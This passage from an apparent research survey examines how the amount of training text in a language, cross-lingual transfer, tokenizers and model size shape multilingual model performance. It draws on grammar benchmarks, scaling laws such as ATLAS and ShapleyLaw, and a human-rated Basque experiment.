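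Arabic is the other language that Burkert and colleagues moved up a tier because of developers' investment, but it shows no sign of a benefit in these games. Its average of 49.3 was below Estonian's 51.7, although Arabic has about five times as many pages in the crawl. However, eight of the nine models scored zero in Arabic on a word-guessing game, and Hakimov and colleagues attribute some such results to the software that reads the answers.

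### Many factors at once

Some researchers have put many rival explanations into one analysis, because testing them one at a time leaves out the others. In *What Drives Performance in Multilingual Language Models?*, Bagheri Nezhad and Agrawal (2024) used decision trees, which repeatedly split the languages into two groups with scores as different as possible. The task was to identify the topic of a text in 204 languages. When they included all the languages with known resource levels, 29 of the 31 trees split first on each language's share of the pretraining data.

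Nearly all of these splits fell at a share between zero and 0.175%, and most effectively separated languages the model had seen in training from those it hadn't. This is evidence that some text is much better than none, but not that quality rises steadily with volume. Among languages missing from the training data, the first split was instead on script and language family. For these languages, a model can only use what it learned from other languages, and it helps if those languages are similar.

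A larger follow-up by Bagheri Nezhad, Agrawal and Pokharel (2024), in *Beyond Data Quantity*, examined twelve factors. Two of them ranked alongside data share and the size of the model. Token similarity measures how much of its vocabulary a language shares with others after tokenization. Country similarity measures how far two languages are spoken in the same countries. Both use the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets have in common divided by the number in either:

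$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If language A is spoken in four countries and language B in three, and they share two, the index is 2/5 = 0.4.

This study is weak evidence about writing. Its generation task was translation from 204 languages into English, so the models wrote only in English. The models, from the BLOOM and XGLM families, had at most 7.5 billion parameters. The ranking comes from SHAP values, which show how much a statistical model relied on each input to predict the scores, not what caused the scores. Token similarity is also hard to separate from data volume as an explanation, because it depends on the tokenizer, which depends on the training text.

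### Are the rivals just consequences of volume?

Wealth and speaker numbers affect writing quality largely by increasing the amount of text available in a language. Tokenization is partly a result of volume, because tokenizers favor languages with more text. Developers who care about a language also collect more text in it. Treating all these factors as separate from volume would therefore understate its importance.

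The amount of text online in a language can't have shaped its grammar or script, which are older than the web. Korean's distance from English still matters because English dominates the training data. A model trained mainly on Japanese might well learn Korean more easily than German. The effect of this distance therefore depends on the volume of English data rather than Korean data.

A cleaner test of the reply is to compare languages with about the same amount of text, because no consequence of volume can explain a difference between them. Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) provide such comparisons in *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, though for understanding rather than writing. They gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short puzzles in 12 languages. One puzzle stated "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asked whether Mary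 deceived Lucy. Native speakers answered 94% to 98% of the questions correctly in every language.

English wasn't the best language for any of the models. GPT-4o scored 94% in Spanish, 92% in Catalan, 89% in Italian and 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 scored 93% in Italian and 75% in English. Grok-3 scored about the same in Spanish, Italian and English. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of data share, based on the page counts in Guo and Sasano's list, is −0.01 for GPT-4o, 0.07 for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.22 for Grok-3.

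The lower score in English than in Spanish is only weak evidence against data volume as the explanation. Both languages have so much text that more of it should hardly help, and small differences between the puzzles could determine which language scores higher. The Catalan and Japanese results are harder to explain by volume. Catalan has less than a two-hundredth of the pages that English has. Japanese makes up slightly more of the crawl than Spanish (5.1% against 4.5%), but the three models scored 59%, 59% and 51% on the Japanese puzzles, while Japanese people got 98% of them right.

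Moskvina and colleagues found that all three models were more accurate in languages whose vocabulary is closer to that of Spanish. Closeness to English mattered less, and for GPT-4o it was associated with lower accuracy. The number of speakers had a much larger effect among languages that don't use the Latin alphabet. With only 12 languages, these effects are hard to separate, since all the close relatives of Spanish in the sample use the Latin alphabet and Japanese is the only language from its family.

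Data volume could still explain the pattern if text in related languages also counts. French, Italian, Portuguese, Romanian and Catalan together make up another 9.8% of the crawl, about twice as much as Spanish, and a model can reuse much of what it learns from them when it writes Spanish. Japanese has no close relative with much text on the web.

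## Does quality still follow volume when the training data are controlled?

Basque makes up about 0.05% of Common Crawl, whether a developer trained on every Basque page or none. A correlation between crawl share and quality therefore compares Basque with other languages, which also differ from it in grammar, distance from English and the wealth of their speakers. It can't show what happens when one model is trained on more Basque text.

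An equation makes the problem clearer. Let $y_{m,l}$ be the score of model $m$ in language $l$, and suppose that

$$y_{m,l} = a_m + c_l + b\,\log V_{m,l}$$

Here $a_m$ is how good the model is in general, $c_l$ is how easy the language and its test are, $V_{m,l}$ is how much text in the language the model was trained on, and $b$ is the effect of volume. If a crawl share stands in for $V$, the last term, like $c_l$, is the same for every model within a language, so only the sum of the two can be estimated from the scores. Estimating $b$ then requires assuming that languages with more text don't tend to be easier.

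Two kinds of comparison avoid that assumption. Researchers can train a separate model for each language on the same amount of text, so that any remaining differences come from $c_l$. Or they can keep the language fixed and vary how much of it a model sees, which cancels $c_l$. Both have been done, mostly with grammar tests, but very few researchers have asked people to rate the writing.

### Agreement in 101 languages

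*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) is a grammar test with 128,321 minimal pairs in 101 languages. They test whether a subject agrees with its verb or participle in number, person or gender. A program made the pairs by taking real sentences from collections that linguists had annotated and replacing one verb form with another, but only where the annotated text gave no sign that the agreement was optional. In Turkish, for instance, a plural subject usually takes a singular verb, so changing a plural verb to a singular one would often produce another correct sentence.

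They evaluated 42 models and estimated how common each language is from a 3.9-trillion-token portion of Common Crawl. They called the least common 60% of languages low-resource, the next 30% mid-resource and the top 10% high-resource. The table shows accuracy for five models before post-training. The Goldfish row covers only 70 of the languages.

| Model | Low-resource (%) | Mid-resource (%) | High-resource (%) | English (%) |
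|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.2 | 90.3 | 96.2 | 99.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 81.1 | 93.9 | 97.8 | 99.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 78.3 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.6 |
| EuroLLM 9B | 72.6 | 92.0 | 95.7 | 99.4 |
| Goldfish | 88.0 | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.4 |

Every model's accuracy rises with a language's frequency in the crawl. Gemma 3 27B is 20 points more accurate in the top group of languages than in the bottom group, and 18 of those points separate low-resource from mid-resource languages. These grammar results show the same correlation as the translation results, with the weakness described above.

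### Models that each learn one language

The control comes from *Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024), which trained 1,154 small models for 350 languages, each on at most one gigabyte of text in a single language. Chang and colleagues adjusted that limit for the number of bytes each language needs to express the same content, so Khmer, which needs 3.9 times as many as English, got a correspondingly larger file. One gigabyte of English is about 200 million tokens, and each model trained on its text ten times. *MultiBLiMP 1.0* gives the models' size as 500 million parameters in one place and 125 million in another. Chang and colleagues give 125 million for the larger models and 39 million for those trained on ten megabytes or less, so Llama 3 8B has at least 64 times as many parameters as any of them.

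If common languages were easier to learn, or had easier test sentences, Goldfish would also do better in them. Jumelet and colleagues checked this with a regression that predicted how strongly a model prefers the correct sentence. The predictors included sentence length, the distance between subject and verb, and the language's frequency in the crawl. Frequency had a positive effect for Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B but not for Goldfish. It was the only predictor whose effect on Goldfish was in the opposite direction from its effect on the other two models.

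This counts against the idea that languages with a lot of web text are simply easier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of volume. Training one model per language removed other differences along with the differences in volume. A model trained only on Danish gets no help from the resemblance between Danish and English, and no developer gave Danish special attention. Any of these differences could explain the effect of frequency on Llama and Gemma.

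The amounts of text were also not quite equal. Only 83 of the 350 languages had a full gigabyte, and the table shows Goldfish about eight points lower in low-resource languages than in the rest, as we would expect if smaller corpora produced worse models. The regression may have hidden part of this effect because it also controlled for how improbable each sentence was under the model. A model trained on less text assigns low probabilities more often, so volume may affect scores partly through those probabilities.

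Goldfish models average 78.8% on MultiBLiMP in Chang and colleagues' tests and 93.8% in Jumelet and colleagues' tests. Chang and colleagues used a general-purpose evaluation program and covered 74 languages instead of 70. The four extra languages are too few to explain a 15-point gap, so scores from the two papers can't be mixed. In both papers, though, Goldfish models score higher on average than larger multilingual models.

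### The same model with ten times as much text

A later grammar test used two sets of Goldfish models, one trained on 100 megabytes of text per model and the other on one gigabyte. The models share an architecture and a training recipe, so this comes close to varying volume alone. Their tokenizers differ because each was built from its own model's training text, but that is one of the ways volume affects a model.

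*BLiMPPI* (Güven, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) uses 12,866 minimal pairs in 33 languages to test words such as "anymore", which normally need a negation. "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, but "She drinks milk anymore" is wrong in standard English. These words are much rarer than agreement, so a model gets fewer examples of them from the same amount of text. The table gives accuracy for seven languages and each model's average across all the languages it covers.

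| Language | Pairs | Goldfish, 100 MB (%) | Goldfish, 1 GB (%) | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Gemma 3 27B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 813 | 62.7 | 93.2 | 92.1 | 97.8 |
| Dutch | 1,771 | 66.6 | 86.6 | 87.8 | 95.8 |
| Czech | 1,213 | 74.5 | 92.4 | 84.8 | 97.2 |
| Slovak | 294 | 77.2 | 96.3 | 68.0 | 95.6 |
| English | 212 | 86.3 | 92.9 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Russian | 4,199 | 93.2 | 97.3 | 98.4 | 99.6 |
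| Finnish | 400 | 95.2 | 98.8 | 92.2 | 95.0 |
| Average | | 86.5 | 94.8 | 88.5 | 97.9 |

Accuracy rose in 28 of the 32 languages that have both Goldfish models, and the average error rate fell by about 60%. This is good evidence that more text in a language improves a model's grammar in that language, at least up to a gigabyte.

Llama 3.1 8B scored 30 points lower in Slovak than in Russian, although both are Slavic languages. The gap was only one point between Goldfish models trained on one gigabyte of each language. But Dutch trails Finnish by 12 points at one gigabyte, perhaps because the Dutch test sentences are harder. They came from a specialist lexicon, while most languages' sentences came from general collections.

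Neither grammar test involves writing, but Chang and colleagues print a small sample of how their English models continue "Goldfish are". The model trained on five megabytes repeats "of the most" in a loop. The ten-megabyte model writes an ungrammatical phrase, and the 100-megabyte model writes a grammatical sentence that makes little sense. The one-gigabyte model writes that goldfish are "a species of fish that are found in the sea", which is fluent but false. One prompt in one language is only an illustration, and the two smallest models also have fewer parameters. Still, the sample matches the researchers' remark that grammatical writing begins to emerge at around 100 megabytes.

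### Volume or share of the mix?

Goldfish was significantly better than Llama 3 8B in 39 of 70 languages, and Llama was significantly better in seven. Across the 70 languages, Goldfish averaged 93.8%, Llama 3 8B 89.4%, and Gemma 3 27B 93.2%. This is surprising if the absolute amount of text is all that matters. Llama 3 was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so a language needed to make up only 0.0013% of the training data to match the 200 million tokens in one gigabyte of English. Many of the 39 languages probably exceeded that share.

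One possible reason is that the languages in a multilingual model compete for the same parameters, so a language with a tiny share of the training data gets little of the model's capacity. If so, a bigger model should help low-resource languages most. Jumelet and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B was significantly better than the 8B version in 48 languages and worse in none. But based on the figures in the first table, the error rate fell least in low-resource languages, by 17%, compared with 37% in mid-resource languages and 42% in high-resource ones. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to be the main reason.

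The tokenizer is another possible explanation. A multilingual model has one vocabulary for all its languages, while each Goldfish model has a 50,000-piece vocabulary for its one language. In MultiBLiMP, models chose the wrong sentence more often when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more pieces than the incorrect one. But Goldfish models made the same kind of mistake, so giving a language its own tokenizer doesn't remove the problem. Training Goldfish with a shared multilingual tokenizer would test the tokenizer's effect directly, but nobody has done this yet.

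The simplest explanation is that Goldfish was sometimes trained on more text. Chang and colleagues searched for resources in each language instead of relying on automatic language labels. For 106 languages, they collected more text than FineWeb2, the large public web corpus, contains. If Llama 3's corpus was similarly thin in those languages, Goldfish's lead is what we would expect if quality follows volume. The amounts are known for XGLM, a multilingual model from 2022, which was trained on over 7,000 times as much Norwegian as Quechua. In 24 of 102 languages, the version of XGLM with 4.5 billion parameters predicted ordinary sentences less well than a simple table of which token tends to follow which.

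The composition of the mix seems to matter for models of similar size. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 1.2 billion parameters trained on an openly licensed collection that has at least ten billion tokens in each of nine languages. The model scored 79.7% on MultiBLiMP, against 69.9% for the one-billion-parameter OLMo, which was trained mainly on English. Here a larger share of the mix also means a larger volume, so this comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

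Güven and colleagues found that accuracy rose significantly with a language's frequency in Common Crawl for the Aya, Llama and Qwen families but not for Gemma and Apertus, whose developers report more balanced training data. (About 40% of Apertus's data is not English.) A ceiling effect could explain this for the largest Gemma model, which averaged 97.9%, but not for the smallest, which averaged 87.9%, about the same as Llama 3.1 8B. So the usual correlation seems to depend partly on developers' choices, weakening when they give small languages a larger share of the training data than the web does.

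### Comparing two models in the same language

EuroLLM 9B and Llama 3 8B are nearly the same size, but EuroLLM's developers concentrated on 35 mostly European languages, 32 of which are in MultiBLiMP. EuroLLM averaged 96.7% on those 32 and Llama averaged 92.7%, with EuroLLM significantly better in 19 of them. Across all 101 languages, EuroLLM scored slightly lower than Llama, at 85.8% against 86.9%. This implies averages of about 81% for EuroLLM and 84% for Llama on the other 69 languages.

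This reversal is more informative than either average. Subtracting one model's score from the other's in the same language cancels $c_l$ from the equation at the start of this section, leaving the difference in general ability plus the effect of the different amounts of text. General ability is the same in every language, so it can't explain why EuroLLM is four points ahead in one group and three and a half points behind in the other. The choice of training languages is the obvious explanation.

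Some doubt remains, because the developers chose related languages, so training on one might have improved the others. They also assembled their own text, which may have been cleaner than Llama's. Jumelet and colleagues say that identifying which properties of the data matter would require better control over the training data.

Giving certain languages extra attention only in post-training had a smaller effect. Aya 8B's developers post-trained it on 23 languages, 18 of them in MultiBLiMP. Aya significantly outperformed the post-trained Llama 3 8B in only eight of those 18 (44%), compared with 59% for EuroLLM's languages.

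Jumelet and colleagues also fitted a regression to the average accuracy of all 42 models, using size, model family and whether the model had gone through post-training. Together these accounted for 94% of the variance, with coefficients of 4.30 for size and −3.29 for post-training. The size coefficient is probably in points per tenfold increase in parameters, since Llama 3 gained 3.3 points between 8 and 70 billion. Post-training lowered accuracy by about three points on average, in line with the losses that Chen and Jumelet measured. Size and post-training therefore matter, but less than the gap between the groups of languages, since Llama 3 8B scored 13 points lower in low-resource languages than in mid-resource ones.

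### Japanese

Developers have built an unusual number of models for Japanese, so researchers can compare many models trained on different amounts of Japanese text. Developers trained some of these models mostly on Japanese from the start. They made others by training existing models further on Japanese text, which is called continual pretraining.

In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda calculated each model's training compute as the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then used their estimates of each model's language mix to work out how much of that compute went to Japanese. Scores on three tests of Japanese culture rose with the logarithm of the Japanese compute, with an R squared of 0.57. Scores on mathematics and academic questions translated from English rose with the logarithm of total compute, with an R squared of 0.60. Mathematical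 ability again seems to carry over from English, while knowledge about Japan seems to come mainly from Japanese text.

Neither result measures writing. Compute also combines model size with the amount of Japanese text, so doubling one and halving the other leaves it unchanged. Comparing a model with a version of itself pretrained further on Japanese text largely avoids this problem. Llama 3.1 8B answered 30.7% of the questions in one culture test correctly, and Swallow, the version of it trained this way, answered 58.3%. The gain on Japanese mathematics problems was smaller, from 53.2% to 60.0%. A Japanese version of Qwen 2.5 improved on all three culture tests, but its score on the Japanese mathematics problems fell from 76.0% to 32.8%.

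Saito, Mizuki and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Build Local Large Language Models*, came closer to measuring written output. They ran 35 models, none of them post-trained, on 19 tests in Japanese and English. They then used principal component analysis to find groups of tests, called components, on which models' scores rise and fall together. One component combined questions about Japan with translation from English into Japanese, which requires a model to write Japanese. Scores on it correlated at 0.779 with the logarithm of the compute used for Japanese, but at only 0.186 with total compute and 0.164 with English compute.

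Translation from Japanese into English belonged to this group much less strongly, which suggests that writing Japanese depends on Japanese text more than reading it does. Summarization in Japanese fits this explanation less well, because it also requires writing Japanese but its scores went with general ability. Perhaps models can reuse the article's phrasing in a summary but have to find their own when translating from English. Comparing models within a single language keeps that language's difficulty constant, but the result is still observational, because the 35 models also differ in their makers, tokenizers and sources of text.

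### People rating Basque text

The most direct evidence comes from *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, in which Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 on additional Basque text and asked Basque speakers to judge the result. Llama 3.1 could already write Basque but made many errors. The added text was 4.3 million documents, about 3.5 billion tokens, from news sites, Wikipedia and filtered web crawls. In the version that allows the cleanest comparison, these documents were the only new source of Basque, and the researchers mixed in English questions and answers that Llama itself had written so that it wouldn't forget how to follow instructions.

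Over 14 days, about 1,680 people typed in their own prompts, saw the answers of two models and chose the better one. They judged the quality of the language separately from the content, and most had high or native proficiency in Basque. Every rater compared two texts in the same language, so differences in strictness between languages don't matter here. The 12,890 judgements gave each model a score $S$, defined so that

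$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(S_i - S_j)/400}}$$

| Model | Basque text added | Language score | Content score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 783 | 766 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5 billion tokens | 1036 | 1031 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.5 billion tokens | 1083 | 1127 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | 1082 | 1150 |
| GPT-4o | – | 1093 | 1183 |

Adding Basque text raised the small model's language score by 253 points, far more than the margin of error of about 12. By the scale's formula, readers would prefer the retrained model's Basque about 65% of the time. Sainz and colleagues compare their scale to chess ratings, which use a steeper formula that would give 81%. The retrained 70B model wrote Basque about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, two leading commercial models of 2024, although its content was weaker than GPT-4o's.

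Model size made less difference to the language. The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B model, but after the same Basque training its language score was only 47 points higher. Its content score was 96 points higher, so size seems to have helped content more than language. The human comparison did not include the 70B model without the Basque text, so it can't show how much the text helped that model.

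This strongly supports reading (b), that adding text in a language improves what the same model writes in it. But when a version of the model had already trained on the Basque documents, training it on them again helped little and sometimes did harm. New text therefore seems to matter more than extra passes over old text.

*Krutrim LLM*, a 2025 technical report on a model for Indian languages, makes a similar comparison between versions of the model with and without continual pretraining. Both versions received identical post-training, and people rated the answers from the one with extra pretraining higher across the major Indic languages. But the company was judging its own product, and it recommends using better text for continual pretraining than for the original training, so the gain may not come from volume alone.

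The Basque experiment used only one amount of text, and Meta hasn't published how much Basque Llama 3.1 was already trained on. We therefore can't calculate how much the writing improves with each tenfold increase in data and compare that with the slopes from round-trip translation. The Basque documents were also carefully filtered, and 3.5 billion tokens is far more than most languages have, so nobody could run the same experiment for a language with a few million words online.

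## How far can text in other languages make up for missing text?

Few languages have close to the 3.5 billion tokens that improved Llama's Basque, but a model also learns about each language from text in others. Much of what it learns about Catalan probably comes from Spanish and French. This effect of training text in one language on performance in another is called cross-lingual transfer. It can also hurt performance, because all the languages share one set of parameters, and an adjustment that improves a model's Spanish may make its Catalan worse.

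Because models can transfer what they learn from one language to another, the amount of text in a language doesn't by itself determine how well they write in it. Suppose two languages have 100 million tokens each, and one has close relatives with 100 billion tokens between them. If each of those tokens is worth 5% of a token in the language itself, the model has the equivalent of 5.1 billion tokens to learn from. For the other language, which has no relatives, it has only the 100 million. Ten times as much text in the language itself would raise this effective volume tenfold for the isolated language, but by only 18%, to 6 billion, for the one with relatives. Both languages have the same crawl share, so crawl share can't predict the difference in how well a model should write in them or in how much more text would help.

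### The ATLAS scaling law

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of text it trained on. Loss is the average error in predicting the next token of unseen text. Most scaling laws describe English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025) fitted one to many languages, using 774 training runs on MADLAD-400, an audited collection of Common Crawl text. The models had between 10 million and 8 billion parameters. Some trained on one language, some on two, and some on a mix of more than 400.

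The law starts from the form that researchers have used for English since 2022:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D_{\text{eff}}^{\,\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective amount of text. $E$ is the error that remains however large the model and the corpus, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the error from too small a model, and the third is the error from too little text. The other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs.

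What is new is the way the law counts text. For a target language $t$,

$$D_{\text{eff}} = S(D_t) + \sum_{i} \tau_i\, S(D_i) + \tau_{\text{other}}\, S(D_{\text{other}})$$

The target language's own tokens, $D_t$, count in full. Up to three other languages each get their own weight, $\tau_i$, and everything else in the mix shares a single weight, $\tau_{\text{other}}$. The law worked better when these three were the languages that appeared most often alongside the target language in the training mixes, rather than the ones expected to help most.

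The function $S$ discounts repeated text. Small languages run out of text quickly, so a model often trains on the same documents many times. If a language has $U$ unique tokens and the model processes $D$, then

$$S(D) = \begin{cases} D & \text{if } D \le U \\[4pt] U\left[1 + \dfrac{1-e^{-\lambda (D/U-1)}}{\lambda}\right] & \text{if } D > U \end{cases}$$

The repetition parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly repeated passes over the same text lose value. Suppose a language has 1 billion unique tokens, the model trains on them five times, and $\lambda$ is 1. The effective amount of data is then $1 + (1 - e^{-4}) \approx 1.98$ billion tokens, so the four extra passes add about as much as another billion new tokens would. A hundred more passes would add almost nothing, since the total can't exceed 2 billion.

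In small languages, models may realistically have to train on the same text repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues trained one set of models on a trillion tokens in 420 languages, and 0.72% of those tokens, or about 7.2 billion, were Swahili. The MADLAD-400 dataset has only 770 million unique tokens of Swahili, so each model went through them more than nine times.

### What the fit implies about volume

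Some of the runs used a single language, with a tokenizer built for it. They are the clearest evidence that the amount of text has an effect, because keeping the language fixed rules out grammar, script and wealth as explanations. Loss fell as text increased in all six languages that Longpre and colleagues plot, and they describe the curves as nearly parallel. The curves for Hindi and Swahili flatten at the end, where the models had begun to train on the same text many times.

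The fitted constants vary more than that description suggests. The table shows the exponent $\beta$, which sets how quickly the error from lack of text shrinks as text is added. With $\beta = 0.41$, ten times as much text cuts this error to 39% of its former size, but with $\beta = 0.26$ only to 55%.

| Language | Unique tokens in MADLAD-400 | Exponent, language's own vocabulary | Exponent, shared multilingual vocabulary |
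|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.8 trillion | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Russian | 705 billion | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| French | 363 billion | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Chinese | 125 billion | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Hindi | 7.9 billion | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Swahili | 0.77 billion | 0.26 | 0.30 |

French seems to benefit more than English from extra text in one column and less in the other, although the training text is the same. The exponents are therefore too uncertain to show that one large language is easier to learn than another. Swahili has the lowest exponent in both columns, but its fit also puts the unavoidable error $E$ at zero, which can't be right for any human language. The results suggest that more text lowers loss in every language tested, at rates that can't be reliably distinguished.

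When a model trains on many languages at once, the number of tokens in a language is no longer enough to predict the model's loss in that language. Longpre and colleagues held back a random fifth of their measurements and predicted them from the rest. A formula that used only the language's own tokens had an R squared of 0.70, and one that also used the tokens of all the other languages had an R squared of 0.98. In a separate test, they held back the largest models. The first formula then had an R squared of −0.75, which is worse than guessing the average every time, and the second had 0.89.

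The rise in R squared from 0.70 to 0.98 doesn't mean that other languages supply 28% of a model's skill. The number of tokens in other languages also partly reflects how long a model trained. Both figures describe runs of different sizes and mixes within the same language, so they aren't comparable with the 0.74 that crawl share achieved across 29 languages. Predicting results for mixes unlike any used in the fit is a harder test of whether the law captures transfer. In that test, R squared was 0.64 using only tokens in the language being predicted, 0.66 when tokens in all other languages were added as a single total, and 0.82 when individual languages had their own weights. It therefore matters which other languages a model trains on, as well as how much text they have.

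### Which languages help each other

Longpre and colleagues measured transfer between pairs of languages with models of 2 billion parameters. One model trained on 42 billion tokens of the target language. Another trained on a half-and-half mix of the target and a partner language until it reached the same loss in the target. If the first model needed $T_{\text{one}}$ tokens and the second $T_{\text{two}}$ in total, then

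$$\text{transfer score} = 2 - \frac{T_{\text{two}}}{T_{\text{one}}}$$

A score of zero means the second model needed 84 billion tokens, 42 billion of them in the target language, so the partner language neither helped nor hurt. If the model needed only 76 billion, 38 billion of them in the target language, the score is about 0.19. Half the score is the fraction of target-language text that the partner language saves.

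The score for how much one language's text helps another was measured directly for pairs among about ten large languages and estimated for the others from runs that took less compute. English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of 30 languages, French for 16 and Spanish for 13. Swedish and Norwegian helped each other, as did Indonesian and Malay. Outside such close pairs, help was often one-sided. Across all pairs, how much language A helped language B had almost no correlation with how much B helped A (−0.11).

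Sharing a script and sharing a language family both improved the score, and script had the larger effect. The average was −0.23 for pairs with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different ones. If these averages are on the scale of the formula, a language needed about 12% more of its own text when it shared a model with a language in the same script, and about 20% more when it shared one with a language in a different script. But 42 billion tokens is more text than most languages have, and scores rose when the models were larger or had trained on fewer tokens. The averages are therefore probably too low for a language with little text and a large model.

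The tokenizer might explain the script effect, because a shared vocabulary often contains few whole words from languages in non-Latin scripts. Von Rad, Stenetorp and Lu (2026), in *Alignment without Transfer*, tested this by training 39 models of about a billion parameters in English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. They used tokenizers built from 419, 20, five or two languages, which gave Arabic and Chinese very different shares of the vocabulary. Adding English to the training helped French, made little difference to German and hurt Arabic and Chinese. This order was the same with all four kinds of tokenizer.

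Better tokenizers made the models' internal representations of a sentence and its translation more alike, but training on English as well did not help the models predict Arabic text. Von Rad and colleagues had only two language pairs in each group, so they can't separate the effect of script from other differences between the languages. They also tested only languages with plenty of text.

Transfer between languages can cross family boundaries, as it does between Japanese and Chinese, which belong to different families but share many characters and words. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyLaw*, trained two models on 100 billion tokens each, half of them Chinese. Nearly all the rest was Spanish for one model and Japanese for the other, and the model trained with Japanese had a clearly lower loss in Chinese. This contradicts an earlier scaling law that He, Benhaim and colleagues proposed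 in *Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, in which the loss in each language family depends only on that family's own share of the training mix.

To measure such contributions, Cao and colleagues used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. A language's Shapley value is the average reduction in loss from adding it to each possible combination of the other languages. Suppose that training on Chinese alone cuts the loss on Chinese text by 5.0, Japanese alone cuts it by 2.0, and an equal mix of the same total size cuts it by 4.8. Japanese contributes 2.0 if added first and −0.2 if added second, so its value is the average, 0.9. Chinese contributes 5.0 or 2.8, so its value is 3.9. The law gives a Japanese token a weight of $e^{0.9-3.9} \approx 0.05$, so it counts for 5% of a Chinese one.

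With weights of this kind, the law predicted held-out losses in Chinese, Spanish and Japanese with an R squared of at least 0.99. In another test, Chinese stayed at 5% of the mix and only the balance between Japanese and Spanish changed. ShapleyLaw explained 93% of the variation in Chinese loss, while the family-based law explained none of it.

Cao and colleagues then used the law to choose a mix of ten languages for a model with 243 million parameters. The mix was 26% English, 20% Chinese, and only 1.5% each French and Spanish. Its average loss per language was 2.41, compared with 2.44 for equal shares and 2.55 for the shares in Common Crawl. English and German text can apparently replace much of the French and Spanish text, at least when the goal is the lowest total loss over ten languages. Such a mix may still leave one language worse off. Their tests with random mixes excluded any mix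 in which a language had 1.5 billion tokens or fewer, because training became unstable, so the tests don't cover the languages for which transfer matters most.

### What it costs to add languages

In a model of fixed size, all languages share a limited number of parameters, so adding languages eventually makes the model worse at the others. Researchers call this the curse of multilinguality. Longpre and colleagues measured it with mixes of four to 50 languages in equal proportions and added the number of languages, $K$, to their formula. They multiplied the error from having too small a model by $K^{\phi}$ and the error from having too little text by $K^{\psi}$, counting only tokens in the language being evaluated as text.

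The fitted values were 0.11 for $\phi$ and −0.04 for $\psi$, so as languages are added, the model must be somewhat larger but each language needs somewhat less text of its own. To serve four times as many languages without raising the loss in any of them, a developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as many tokens in total. Each language then has 32% fewer tokens than before, and transfer from the other languages makes up the difference.

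By a rough estimate from the same formula, a model trained on 50 languages instead of one, and made about 2.6 times as large, could reach the same loss in each language with about a third of the text. That reduction would matter to a developer, but German has about 60,000 times as many pages in Common Crawl as Fijian, and a factor of three closes about a tenth of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Fijian may gain more than average, since the fit covers eight languages and ignores repeated text, but the formula gives no reason to expect transfer to close most of the gap.

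In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) report results that seem at first to contradict this. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 40% of them English, and raised the number of other languages from 25 to 400. When they kept the languages in their natural proportions, the loss in English was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages, and the loss in the other languages also stayed stable. When they boosted the smaller languages, the loss in the others rose by up to about 0.1, and by less if each language kept the same number of tokens as before.

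The two results are consistent because the new languages brought different amounts of text. In natural proportions, the 200th to 400th most common languages add hardly any tokens, so they take little capacity and little text from the rest. Longpre and colleagues gave every language an equal share, so each new one competed fully with the others for both. The boosted mix gave the new languages an intermediate share and caused an intermediate amount of harm. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the harm to limited model capacity and noisy text in small languages, rather than to the number of languages itself.

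They also varied the amount of English. When they kept 90 billion tokens in 29 other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the mix, performance in those languages did not get worse. When they fixed the total at 100 billion tokens, loss in those languages stayed about the same until English reached roughly 40% of the mix, then rose as English replaced their text. In these experiments, the amount of text in a language still mattered, but its share of the mix mattered much less as long as there was enough text.

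A model can grow without using more computation for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, part of the network consists of many alternative blocks, called experts, and only a few work on any one token. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (Dag, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) compared models with one expert and with 32 as the number of languages grew from 12 to 200. It kept the amount of text in each of the original 12 languages the same, so only the competition from other languages changed. The average rise in loss for those 12 languages was 0.080 with one expert and 0.014 with 32. This supports the view that adding languages worsens performance in the original ones because the model lacks capacity. It also fits *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality* (2026), which notes that the harm is disproportionately large in small models and may be slight in very large ones.

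Adding languages to a model can raise its loss on some of the original languages even when their average loss stays the same. When Dag and colleagues expanded a model from 50 to 200 languages, they needed 1.92 times as much computation to bring the average loss of the original 50 back to its old level, and 32 of the 50 still had a higher loss than before. It took 2.32 times the original computation to reach a setting in which none did.

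### When a language has very little text

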